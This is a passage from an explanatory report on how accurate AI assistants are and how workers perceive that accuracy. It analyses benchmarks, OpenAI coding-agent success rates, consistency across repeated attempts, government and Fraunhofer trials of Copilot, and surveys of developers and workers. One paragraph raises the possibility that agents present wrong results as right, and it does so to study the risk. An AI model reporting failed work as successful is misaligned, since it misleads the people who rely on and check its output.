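|---|---|---|---|
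| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 points |

Every model does worse on the tasks that its developers could not see. Harder tasks could explain a general fall, but the ranking also changes, with Fable 5 last of the five on the public tasks and first on the unseen ones. Developers may have tuned some models to the public tasks more than others, or the two sets of tasks may cover different mixes of occupations. A worker who finds Fable 5 better than its public score implies is therefore not necessarily overrating it.

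Scores drop further when testers look for work that is hard even for specialists. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on a benchmark covering law, finance, chip design, cybersecurity and seven other fields. The researchers picked fields where they expect the most capable AI to be worth the most, and deliberately left out government, insurance and real estate. Because the tasks were chosen to be hard, the score does not show how often an assistant would fail at routine work, such as tidying a paralegal's correspondence.

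The contrast between tidy questions and open ones is widest in medicine. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab et al., 2024) reported that a Google model correctly answered 91.1% of MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question includes all the relevant facts. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested three models on written descriptions of ten medical situations. Without human users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but recommended the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor, in only 56.3%.

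Both percentages come from the same models and patients. A doctor who tested an assistant by asking for diagnoses would rate it highly, unlike one who asked what the patient should do next. The models date from 2024 and newer ones should do better, but their diagnoses and their advice on next steps may not improve at the same rate.

### Different jobs, different success rates

AI developers have started to measure how often AI succeeds at work their own staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents that carry out research tasks inside the company. Between August and mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

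Two researchers at such a company could both judge agents perfectly and still give very different general opinions of them in a survey. One who gives agents nine monitoring tasks for every coding task of this kind would see them succeed about 74% of the time, while one with the opposite mix would see them succeed about 30% of the time. The average of their answers would not describe how agents perform on either researcher's work.

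Success also falls with the length of the task. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they finished 35%, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. If they had learned to avoid hopeless tasks, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. If they had started assigning harder tasks, it would understate the improvement. An office worker's impression of an assistant has the same weakness, because people who learn which tasks it does badly will stop assigning them and see fewer errors.

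Failure rates on these tasks can include attempts where the agent stopped halfway and asked for help as well as attempts where it presented a wrong result as right, so they are not strictly error rates. Wrong results presented as right are much worse for someone who has to decide how carefully to check. A success rate of 25% would be tolerable if the agent admitted failure in the other 75% of attempts, but alarming if it produced plausible code that did the wrong thing.

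Hong and colleagues saw a related pattern in Epoch's October round. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgment or pick up a style from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. But Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. When testers remove tasks that AI has mastered, the average score on the rest understates how well it does across the whole job.

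### Two assistants that are both right 90% of the time

All the rates so far describe single attempts or averages of them, so they don't measure consistency. Suppose two hypothetical assistants answer the same 100 questions. Assistant X always gets the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong. Assistant Y always gets the same 80 right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right on any attempt. On a single try, X gets 90 right and Y gets an average of 80 + 20 × ½ = 90 right.

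Over five tries, X is still right every time on 90 questions. Y has a (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting an uncertain question right all five times, so on average it is right every time on 80 + 20 × 1/32 ≈ 80.6 questions, or about 81%.

| Share of the 100 questions | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 90% | 90% |
| Right on both of two tries | 90% | 85% |
| Right on all five tries | 90% | about 81% |
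| Right at least once in five tries | 90% | about 99% |

The last row shows what Y can do, and the row above it shows what a user can rely on Y to do. For X, the two rows are the same. On Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, X averages 1 and Y averages 0.8 over the 100 questions.

A worker who asks each question once cannot tell the two assistants apart, even if the worker recognises every error. X makes exactly 10 errors, Y usually makes between 6 and 14, and a wrong answer from one looks no different from a wrong answer from the other. The worker would need to see how the assistant answers the same question on another attempt, so asking more questions helps only if some are repeats. If the worker asks a random 20 of the questions a second time, there is about a 90% chance that Y will switch between right and wrong on at least one, whereas X never will.

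The difference also affects how well a worker can check, because matching answers are good evidence only if the assistant's errors vary from run to run. Suppose a worker asks each question three times, as *The Checking Problem* recommends, and accepts only answers that agree on all three runs. Suppose also that whenever an assistant gets a given question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. With Y, the worker accepts 85 answers on average, of which 2.5 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers falls from 10% to about 3%. With X, the worker accepts all 100, and 10 are still wrong.

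If five colleagues each ask Y all 100 questions once, each sees about 10 errors, but together they see errors on about 19 different questions. They will disagree about which questions Y handles badly, and one colleague may rely on Y for a task that another no longer gives it. With X, they would all see the same 10 errors and could warn one another. Users can therefore disagree because an assistant is inconsistent, even if they all judge what they see correctly.

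### Consistency in current models

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models for this kind of consistency on tasks that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 prompts, in groups of four close variants of the same task. A model gets full credit for a group only if it succeeds across repeated runs and across the variants.

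The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across each group of prompts, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, the top models failed at least once on about one group in seven. Someone who regularly asks one type of question, with the details changing each time, is therefore much more likely to see an error at some point than someone who asks a single question.

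All five models answered correctly at least once in every group. They resemble Assistant Y more than Assistant X, because they could do the tasks but did not always succeed. The match is not exact, because a model can get credit for one success in a group even if it always fails on another variant. The difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent. A worker who sees a model like the least consistent one succeed a few times has learned very little about how it will perform later.

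Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. An office worker who has only used an assistant for emails might reasonably trust it, and so not expect it to misread a screenshot of a table or a photographed receipt.

Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so failures are more common on the exam than on easy questions in ordinary use. But the error rate for office work could still be much higher than 2% to 4%, because the exam's questions come complete in a single message and need no background knowledge, long documents or judgment about what a client wants.

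The vocabulary Kelly and colleagues use also differs from that of workplace surveys. They use "reliability" to mean consistently correct output and explicitly exclude service stability, which was the main subject of the Fraunhofer survey's reliability item.

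## Workplace trials in which staff rated Microsoft 365 Copilot

Employers testing an AI assistant usually ask staff what they think of it but seldom count the errors in its output. Research organisations and government departments in Germany, Britain and Australia ran such trials of Copilot in 2024 and early 2025. In the Fraunhofer survey, staff rated output quality, technical reliability and harm from incorrect output separately.

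### The Fraunhofer survey

In May 2024 Fraunhofer gave Copilot licences to 550 of its roughly 32,000 employees. Its institutes and central departments nominated people to match the workforce in age, gender, area of work and experience with AI, so the sample was not random. Schmidt and colleagues invited everyone with a licence to answer repeated surveys and analysed two rounds. In November and December 2024, 106 people answered, 66 in science and 40 in administration. In March and April 2025, 90 answered, 51 in science and 39 in administration. Few people answered in both rounds, so a change in the average may only mean that different people replied.

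The table gives the average answer to each question, on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Average rating | Scientists, late 2024 | Scientists, spring 2025 | Administrators, late 2024 | Administrators, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output quality | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Technical reliability | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Harm from incorrect output | −2.32 | −2.47 | −2.41 | −2.29 |

Quality ratings were lukewarm. In late 2024, the average scientist barely agreed that Copilot's output was correct, complete and good, but both groups strongly disagreed that wrong output did harm. Many staff seem to have noticed faults in the output and thought they had little effect, rather than thinking Copilot was almost always right.

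Administrators rated quality higher than scientists did in late 2024 (p = .018), but the gap had mostly closed by spring. The scientists' rating rose by 0.47 points (p = .067). If there were no real change, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about one point. Schmidt and colleagues ran 24 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so about one would be expected to fall below the usual 5% threshold even if no real differences existed.

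### How much the averages can show

While the scientists' quality rating rose, their harm rating hardly moved (p = .556). The harm ratings were already close to −3, the lowest possible score, so this result is weak evidence that harm does not depend on quality. The published effect sizes, which are differences between averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary), imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.0 to 1.4 for the harm ratings. With so few respondents, the scientists' average would have had to fall by about 0.7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It started at −2.32, so it could fall by only 0.68 points.

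The averages may also hide a minority who saw harm. If 80% of staff answered −3 and 20% answered 0, the average would be −2.4 and the standard deviation 1.2, close to the real figures. Other patterns would also fit, but it would matter if a fifth of staff did not rule out harm.

The reliability figures for administrators probably contain a misprint. The average rises by 0.02, from 1.13 to 1.15, but the table gives an effect size of 0.24 for the change, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.08. That is too small, because whole-number answers that average 1.13 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.34, and the gap between the two groups in late 2024 implies one of about 1.4. The p-values agree with the effect sizes, so the error is probably in the average. A spring average of about 1.45 would fit. The change would still not be statistically significant (p = .282), so the conclusion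 that reliability ratings stayed flat still holds, but with weaker support than the printed averages suggest.

A harder problem is that the harm question is ambiguous. Staff could have taken it to mean either how harmful wrong output could be or how often it causes harm. Someone who checks every draft might rate the potential harm as high, because an uncaught error could be serious, but the frequency as low, because checking keeps errors from doing harm. Low ratings are therefore easier to understand if most staff had frequency in mind. If they were rating potential harm, they thought wrong output wouldn't matter much even if nobody caught it, and checking would not explain their low ratings.

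### Several routes to a low harm rating

Schmidt and colleagues offer two explanations, basic trust and established checking routines. Checking prevents harm, whereas staff could feel trust whether or not any harm was occurring.

If general trust in Copilot drove the harm ratings, people who thought better of its output should have reported less harm. In late 2024, administrators rated quality 0.62 points higher than scientists did, but their harm rating was only 0.09 points lower. This is weak evidence against the trust explanation, because harm ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that most of any difference would be hidden. Comparing each person's quality and harm ratings would be a better test. Schmidt and colleagues have the data to do this but report only group averages.

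The survey had no question about checking, and nobody counted errors, so other explanations are possible: Copilot may have made few errors, its errors may have been harmless, staff may have used it only for low-stakes work, or they may not have noticed harm that occurred. The table applies the formula for uncaught errors to four invented offices that each produce 200 outputs a month. It also includes the share of uncaught errors that do harm and the share of that harm that staff hear about.

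| Invented office | Errors made | Errors uncaught | Harmful errors | Harmful errors staff hear about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Thorough checking | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Harmless errors or low-stakes work | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unnoticed harm | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

Staff in all four offices hear of about one harmful error a year and could truthfully answer −3, but errors in the last office do ten times as much harm as in the others. The third row has two possible explanations, which give the same result now but could lead to different results later. Giving Copilot more important work may be safe if its errors are trivial in themselves, such as American spellings. But if the errors are serious and the work is unimportant, harm will rise as soon as staff use Copilot for contracts.

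An employer could fill in the first two columns of the table by saving each Copilot draft and the version staff sent, then having an expert mark the errors in both. None of the trials did this, but some collected evidence on parts of the table.

### Errors that staff noticed

Britain's Department for Business and Trade asked staff about false output in a trial reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random. In November it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and analysed 300 of the diaries. One question was whether they had ever "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot. 22% said yes, 43% said no, 11% were unsure, 22% gave no answer and 3% had not used it. The share who had noticed something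 false could therefore be from 22% to about 54%, depending on how many of those who were unsure or gave no answer had done so.

Of the staff who answered yes or no, 34% said they had noticed at least one falsehood. This is a share of people, which is very different from an error rate. Licence holders used Copilot an average of 72 times over the whole pilot, or probably around 43 times by the week of the diary. If everyone had used it equally often, with the same chance of noticing a falsehood each time, that chance would have been about one in a hundred. This is only a rough guide because real use was uneven, and it leaves out every falsehood that staff took to be true.

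How often people noticed false output also depended on what they used Copilot for. Interviewees who used it in limited ways seldom reported any, and those who used it only to polish the tone and grammar of their own emails reported none. Someone who uses Copilot only for such editing can correctly say that it rarely invents things in that work, but their experience doesn't show how often it would do so in research.

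Only two of the 300 diarists were dissatisfied with Copilot overall, so at most two of the 66 who had noticed a falsehood were dissatisfied. That fits poorly with the experiments on algorithm aversion. Staff may have been more forgiving because they could edit the drafts, or the people who reacted most strongly may not have returned a diary.

More than 50 agencies took part in an Australian government trial in 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) draws on surveys, interviews and 17 focus groups. It reports that most focus group participants had seen inaccurate or invented output, typically "believable but ill-informed statements". They also complained that Copilot retrieved outdated or irrelevant documents and cited no more than three sources, without showing why it had chosen them.

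The large gap between "most" and 22% may not reflect a difference in how often Copilot was wrong. In a focus group, one person's story can remind others of similar experiences, while a diarist using a drop-down menu has to remember alone. People who agree to join a focus group may also have more to say. If the method affects perceived harm this much, a focus group at Fraunhofer might have produced a less reassuring picture than the single survey question did.

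The wording of a question can lead people to answer about something other than errors. In *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2024) asked staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about ethical concerns after a six-month trial. Of 171 respondents, 63% had none, 18% had some and 17% were unsure. Most concerns were about privacy, such as Copilot finding documents without their creators' knowledge, and misleading output was only one of several others. The 63% therefore doesn't show how many respondents thought Copilot's errors were harmless.

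### Where ratings and graded work disagreed

The Department for Business and Trade came closest to measuring errors. It watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do short, fictional tasks while sharing their screens. One set of tasks was to analyse a dataset in Excel and present the results on a PowerPoint slide, and the other was to summarise two reports and write an email about them. An analyst who didn't know which outputs had involved Copilot scored them for accuracy from 1 to 5. The diaries show how often staff were satisfied with Copilot when they used it for similar tasks in their real work.

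| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Diary entries that were satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | at least 74% |
| Making a slide | 1.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | at least 74% |
| Writing an email | 4.3 | 4.0 | at least 74% |

For slides, summaries and emails, the order of the ratings matches the order of the accuracy scores. Staff were least satisfied with slides, where accuracy was poor, and more satisfied with the written tasks, where it was good. The exception is data analysis, which satisfied most diarists even though Copilot users scored only 1.5 for accuracy in the test and did worse than colleagues without the tool. Diarists also reported that Copilot saved them an average of 0.6 hours per analysis, after the department adjusted for unused output and unnecessary tasks. In the test, Copilot users took about four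 and a half minutes longer than those without it.

Satisfaction could have been low for slides but not for data analysis because anybody can see that a slide is badly laid out, whereas a wrong total in a spreadsheet looks the same as a right one. The evidence is thin, however. Only three Copilot users did the Excel task, and the same three made the slides, so one weak participant could have lowered both scores. The people and the work also differed between the test and the diaries, and staff may be satisfied with an output because it was quick or gave them a starting point, as well as because it was accurate. The department treats the scores as supplementary evidence.

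The comparison still suggests a weakness in the Fraunhofer survey, in which staff gave one quality rating for all their uses of Copilot. If they judged it as their British counterparts did, that rating would mix accurate impressions of written work with overly generous ones of data analysis, and nobody could separate the two.

### What people said about checking

Like Fraunhofer, CSIRO is a large research organisation outside universities. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 people from the CSIRO trial. Participants overwhelmingly held themselves responsible for the accuracy of anything they used. One said, "I should be accountable for not checking the result", and another would not send anything out without double-checking it. Many found that verifying and correcting the output used up much of the time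 it had saved.

These interviews are the best evidence for the checking explanation. Schmidt and colleagues cite them, but on how long correction takes and which kinds of task suit Copilot. The interviews record only what people said, and few would admit to forwarding a summary unread. The interviewers also came from the IT department responsible for making the trial a success. Participants who said that users ought to check may not do so themselves when they are busy.

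Interviewees in the British trial told the Department for Business and Trade that they regularly checked Copilot's outputs, but some did not check thoroughly when they weren't going to share the result. Someone who reads a faulty summary in private may still repeat its mistake in a meeting or base a decision on it, and by then nobody will connect the mistake with Copilot.

In the diaries, staff also reported whether they spent more or less time on checks than when doing the same job without Copilot. They spent less time in 51% of cases when writing an email and 48% when transcribing or summarising a meeting, but more time in 30% of cases when making slides. Less time could mean that the output had fewer errors or that staff looked less carefully. For data analysis, staff said in 15% of entries that the checks were not comparable or that they had not checked at all. The department had asked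 separately whether staff checked each output, but the published chart combines the two answers, so it does not give the share who skipped the check.

The Australian trial gives some reason to doubt that managers would catch the errors staff miss. The Digital Transformation Agency reports that 61% of managers could not confidently recognise Copilot's output. A manager who can't tell which drafts are AI-generated can still catch a wrong figure, but can't give those drafts extra scrutiny. If staff expect the manager to catch errors while the manager assumes that staff have checked, both could report low harm without a sound basis.

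### Keeping Copilot away from important work

Staff in the trials appear to have used Copilot mainly for tasks where errors would do little damage. At CSIRO, most participants felt no ethical discomfort with its suggestions because they had used it for uncontroversial tasks such as drafting text and summarising meetings. Staff in the wider Australian trial mostly summarised information and rewrote text. In the British diaries, meeting summaries, emails and summaries of written messages made up 39% of the 1,424 recorded uses. People in legal and policy roles, where a single wrong word can matter, told the Department for Business and Trade that they found Copilot less suitable.

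The Government Digital Service ran a larger trial with 20,000 UK government employees in late 2024. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* quotes the findings on particular professions. Human resources staff had "significant concern" about accuracy in work such as grievances and performance reviews, where an error could damage the employer's reputation. Finance staff complained that Copilot struggled with complex data and lacked built-in verification. Such concern could limit harm by keeping Copilot out of sensitive work. It also shows that people can think an error would be serious without ever having seen one cause damage.

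At Fraunhofer, staff strongly agreed that using Copilot was voluntary, with averages between 2.63 and 2.80. They could avoid using it for risky tasks, so the low-stakes explanation is plausible there too. But they found it particularly useful for information gathering, analysis and writing, and an error in a research organisation's analysis could have serious consequences. The survey did not record how often they used it for each purpose or what depended on the result.

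In the British pilot, diarists had to say how important each task was to their role, but they answered the question about false information only once, for the pilot as a whole. The department therefore could not tell from their answers whether the falsehoods they noticed were in important work.

Tasks that seem low-stakes can also become important later. Staff at the Australian Treasury found that Copilot sometimes attributed statements in documents to the wrong source, which made its summaries incorrect. A meeting summary seems unimportant while everyone remembers the meeting, but six months later it may be the only record of who agreed to what.

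### Ratings of the finished work

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, is the most recent of the government evaluations, although its surveys date from February and March 2025. It compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 staff without a licence. Of the users, 73% said Copilot had improved their work. After adjusting for differences in job, grade, background and enthusiasm for AI, the department estimated that having Copilot raised staff's satisfaction with the quality of their work by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale.

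Including a comparison group is better than surveying users alone because it gives some idea of how satisfied similar people are without Copilot. But staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated, and the department took no measurements before the trial, so users may have been more satisfied with their work from the start. All the outcomes were self-reported, so the 0.49 points are a difference in staff opinions. The evaluation did not objectively measure whether the work contained fewer errors.

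Another difference is that Fraunhofer's staff rated the content Copilot generated, while British staff rated their own work, usually after editing. Many users at the Department for Work and Pensions called Copilot's text a useful starting point that still needed human judgement. A person who corrects all five errors in a draft can produce a better report than they would have written alone, but that improvement doesn't show how often Copilot's drafts are wrong. The Digital Transformation Agency's finding that 61% of Australian staff thought Copilot had improved their work has the same limitation.

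### People who gave up on Copilot

The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) shows more clearly than the other evaluations how dissatisfied users can drop out of the results. The Treasury gave Copilot to 218 volunteers for 14 weeks in 2024. Some found that it gave inaccurate or inconsistent answers and invented content, and some stopped using it. One person lost confidence after noticing "obvious errors" in a few early tests, much as research on algorithm aversion would predict.

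Only 136 people answered the final survey, and just 2% of them said they had never used Copilot during the trial. The organisers and some participants reported that people with poor experiences had withdrawn from the trial and its messages. The evaluators therefore believe the survey results are probably too positive.

Volunteering is a separate source of bias, and the Department for Business and Trade could test for it because it had assigned some licences at random. Volunteers and randomly chosen staff were about equally satisfied. However, the randomly chosen staff held about 30% of the licences and returned only 18% of the diaries. Those who replied may have been the ones who liked Copilot, in which case their satisfaction would be weak evidence about the rest.

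About four in five licence holders at Fraunhofer are missing from the results for late 2024. The 106 who answered gave an average harm rating of −2.35. If the other 444 had averaged −1, the overall average would have been −1.26, which is still low but no longer near the bottom of the scale. For the overall average to reach zero, they would have had to average about +0.56. Most licence holders therefore probably saw little harm, but exactly how little is much less certain than the published averages suggest.

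## Surveys of perceived accuracy, checking and remembered mistakes

Most of the Copilot trials collected opinions about one product, often from only a few hundred people. General surveys cover more occupations and countries, and some ask questions that Fraunhofer's did not, such as whether people check AI output and whether AI has led them to make mistakes. Survey researchers don't see the output, so they depend on what people noticed, remember and are willing to admit. The wording of the questions also affects the results, sometimes enough to turn a minority into a large majority.

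### Why developers' trust in AI appeared to triple

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a large annual survey of software developers. In 2025, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust at 29%, down from 40% in earlier years. According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The three figures for 2025 (33%, 29% and 31%) may cover different groups of respondents, but a change in the question matters more than the differences between them.

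In 2025, respondents said whether they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, they chose one of six statements, most of which attached a condition to trust.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trusts the output when it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trusts it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
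| Does not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin "I trust it". A developer who thinks AI-written code is wrong one time in five, and therefore tests all of it, might have reported distrusting its accuracy in 2025. In 2026 the same developer would most naturally choose the answer about output that is easy to verify, and Stack Overflow would count them as trusting AI even though their opinion had not changed.

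The share who trust AI in 2026 is 7% if trust must cover important decisions, 23% if it must cover many tasks, 39% if low-risk tasks are enough, and 87% if trusting only what one can verify also counts. The 2025 figure was 31%, so the surveys don't show whether trust rose or fell. The share who viewed AI tools favourably, which Stack Overflow reported in both years, rose only from 60% to 62%, so a rise in trust from 31% to 87% is hard to believe. The sample also changed, from more than 49,000 people in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026, fewer than half of whom answered the trust question.

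Answers to the 2026 question still show that almost half of developers make their trust depend on being able to check AI's work. This fits how they use AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Developers therefore see most of AI's errors in work where they are well placed to spot them. Their opinion of its accuracy may be sound for that work but a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

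In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, but that question did not cover how often respondents open those sources.

### How often people think AI is wrong

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* draws on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by researchers at Google and the research institute of the Ad Council, which makes public service advertising. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. It represents the public rather than workers, and fewer than half of respondents used AI for work at all.

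Most respondents (70%) said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, while 18% said rarely and 2% said never. The 2% were certainly wrong, but the other answers are too vague to check, because "sometimes" could mean one output in five or one in five hundred.

The researchers then listed five kinds of mistake. Respondents thought factual errors and statements experts would reject were the most common, with 21% saying each happens often. They thought typing and grammatical errors were less common, and 30% said these never happen. That order is plausible for current assistants, which write fluently whether or not they are right. But the list did not include omissions, which made up over three quarters of the major errors that clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study found in AI-written medical notes.

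Listing a mistake in a survey question can change people's answers, because it reminds them of something they would not have mentioned. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 US participants scenarios involving a fictional chatbot, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Only 27% mentioned failures such as hallucinations, whereas when the Google survey included making things up on a list, most respondents agreed that AI does this at least sometimes. Li and colleagues also found that people were widely aware of failures visible in the output, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, for instance in how developers collect data.

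### Who thinks AI makes many mistakes

The Google survey also shows which people are most likely to say that AI makes mistakes "often" or "very often". It reports the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an answer in two groups. The odds are the share of people who give the answer divided by the share who do not. Each ratio in the table adjusts for the other attitudes in the model.

| Groups compared | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
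|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely concerned about AI, against not concerned | 4.55 | 2.91 to 7.11 |
| Very familiar with AI, against not familiar | 2.64 | 1.55 to 4.48 |
| Uses AI for both work and personal tasks, against non-users | 0.92 | 0.62 to 1.37 |
| Finds AI very or extremely useful, against not useful | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.45 |

An odds ratio of 4.55 means that very concerned people have 4.55 times the odds of saying that AI often makes mistakes, not that they are 4.55 times as likely to say it. If 20% of unconcerned people say it, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.55 gives odds of about 1.14 for very concerned people, or 53%. If 40% of people who find AI useless say that it often makes mistakes, the ratio of 0.26 implies that about 15% of those who find it very useful do. Both differences are large, but smaller than they would be if the odds ratios were ratios of percentages.

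People who find AI useful report fewer mistakes, which could reflect either the affect heuristic or accurate observation. Concern about AI is equally hard to interpret, because it can result from seeing errors but can also lead people to expect them.

More surprisingly, the survey found no clear difference between users and non-users in how often they think AI is wrong. If people learned this by using AI, the two groups should disagree, unless non-users had formed much the same idea from news and conversation. The result is weaker evidence against learning through use than it seems, because the confidence interval allows for a moderate difference in either direction and the model adjusts for familiarity and usefulness. If using AI changes people's minds by making them familiar with it, the adjustment removes that part of the effect.

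The same attitudes predicted trust in AI's results much better than they predicted answers about mistakes. People who found AI very useful had 21 times the odds of high trust compared with those who found it useless, although the confidence interval runs from 8 to 54. The model of trust had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the model of mistakes. Answers about trust therefore seem to reflect a person's general attitude to AI more than answers about mistakes do, so researchers who want to compare opinions with error rates would do better to ask about mistakes.

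### What "yes, I check" means

The Google survey also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check AI results. Of the 890 people who gave valid answers, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes. That total includes 250 who broadly said yes and 117 who said they always check. Another 24% said they rarely or never check.

Someone who answered "yes" could be looking up every figure or just occasionally rereading a paragraph. Only a quarter of respondents mentioned comparing the output with another source, though others may have done so without saying it, since they could write as little as they liked. A further 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which catches few plausible-looking errors.

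Some people said they checked AI output at first and stopped as they came to trust it. This could be complacency, or a reasonable response to a tool that kept proving accurate. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the early checks found errors and how many errors they missed.

The researchers also asked respondents to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in disclaimers. About four respondents liked the instruction "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it. The ratio was only about 1.5 to 1 for a statement that AI can make mistakes, and text about AI giving inconsistent answers was particularly unpopular. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* recommends practical advice on how to check output rather than vague, repeated warnings. But the exercise did not measure whether anyone checked more after reading a disclaimer, and people can act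 on a warning they dislike.

None of the tested disclaimers included an error rate, though some respondents wanted one. One respondent asked, "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?" A user with answers to both questions could decide which outputs to check and how much to rely on the checks.

### Mistakes reported in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of workers. The University of Melbourne researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees, between November 2024 and January 2025. The university and the consulting firm KPMG funded the work. Two results have received particular attention, although the full answers look less dramatic. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they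 had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

| "At your work, how often have you…" | Never | Rarely | Sometimes, often or very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Put less effort into work, knowing AI could help | 28% | 21% | 51% |

Both headline figures include people who answered "rarely". Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, call the 66% "staggering" but don't mention that more than a third of that group answered "rarely".

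The question also doesn't specify a time period, so people who have used AI more have had more chances to skip a check. Someone who has used AI 200 times, with a 1% chance of skipping the check each time, would have an 87% chance of having skipped at least one. A majority of workers could therefore truthfully say they had relied on AI output without checking it, even if they nearly always checked.

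The same employees look more careful when asked about good behaviour. The survey asked how often they engage critically with AI in five ways, such as verifying accuracy before using the output. On average across the five, about half said they do so most of the time or always. Only 4% to 7% said they never do, depending on the activity. A worker who checks nine outputs in ten belongs both to this careful half and to the 66% who have relied on AI without evaluating it.

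The question about mistakes also misses any that people didn't find or didn't trace to AI. As with Fraunhofer's low harm ratings, the 44% who said "never" could therefore include both careful checkers and people who never learn of their errors. If an employer began reviewing finished work more strictly, more staff would discover their mistakes, and the share reporting mistakes could rise while fewer errors reached clients. The question also doesn't distinguish a wrong date that a colleague corrected from a wrong figure that the company published.

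These answers are hard to interpret, as the results on training show. Among employees with AI training, 53% said they regularly engaged critically with AI, compared with 40% of those without. But trained employees also reported more inappropriate and complacent use, at an average of 63% against 46% across the behaviours in the survey. This difference remained after Gillespie and colleagues allowed for how often people used AI. Training may have made people overconfident. It may also have made them better at recognising careless habits, and so more likely to report them.

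Controlling for employees' knowledge of AI, the benefits and problems they had experienced, and their employer's policies, those who trusted AI more reported engaging with it less critically. That fits the idea that trust reduces checking. But these are broad opinions about AI at work, and someone may trust it with a meeting summary but not with a contract.

### Confidence in particular tasks

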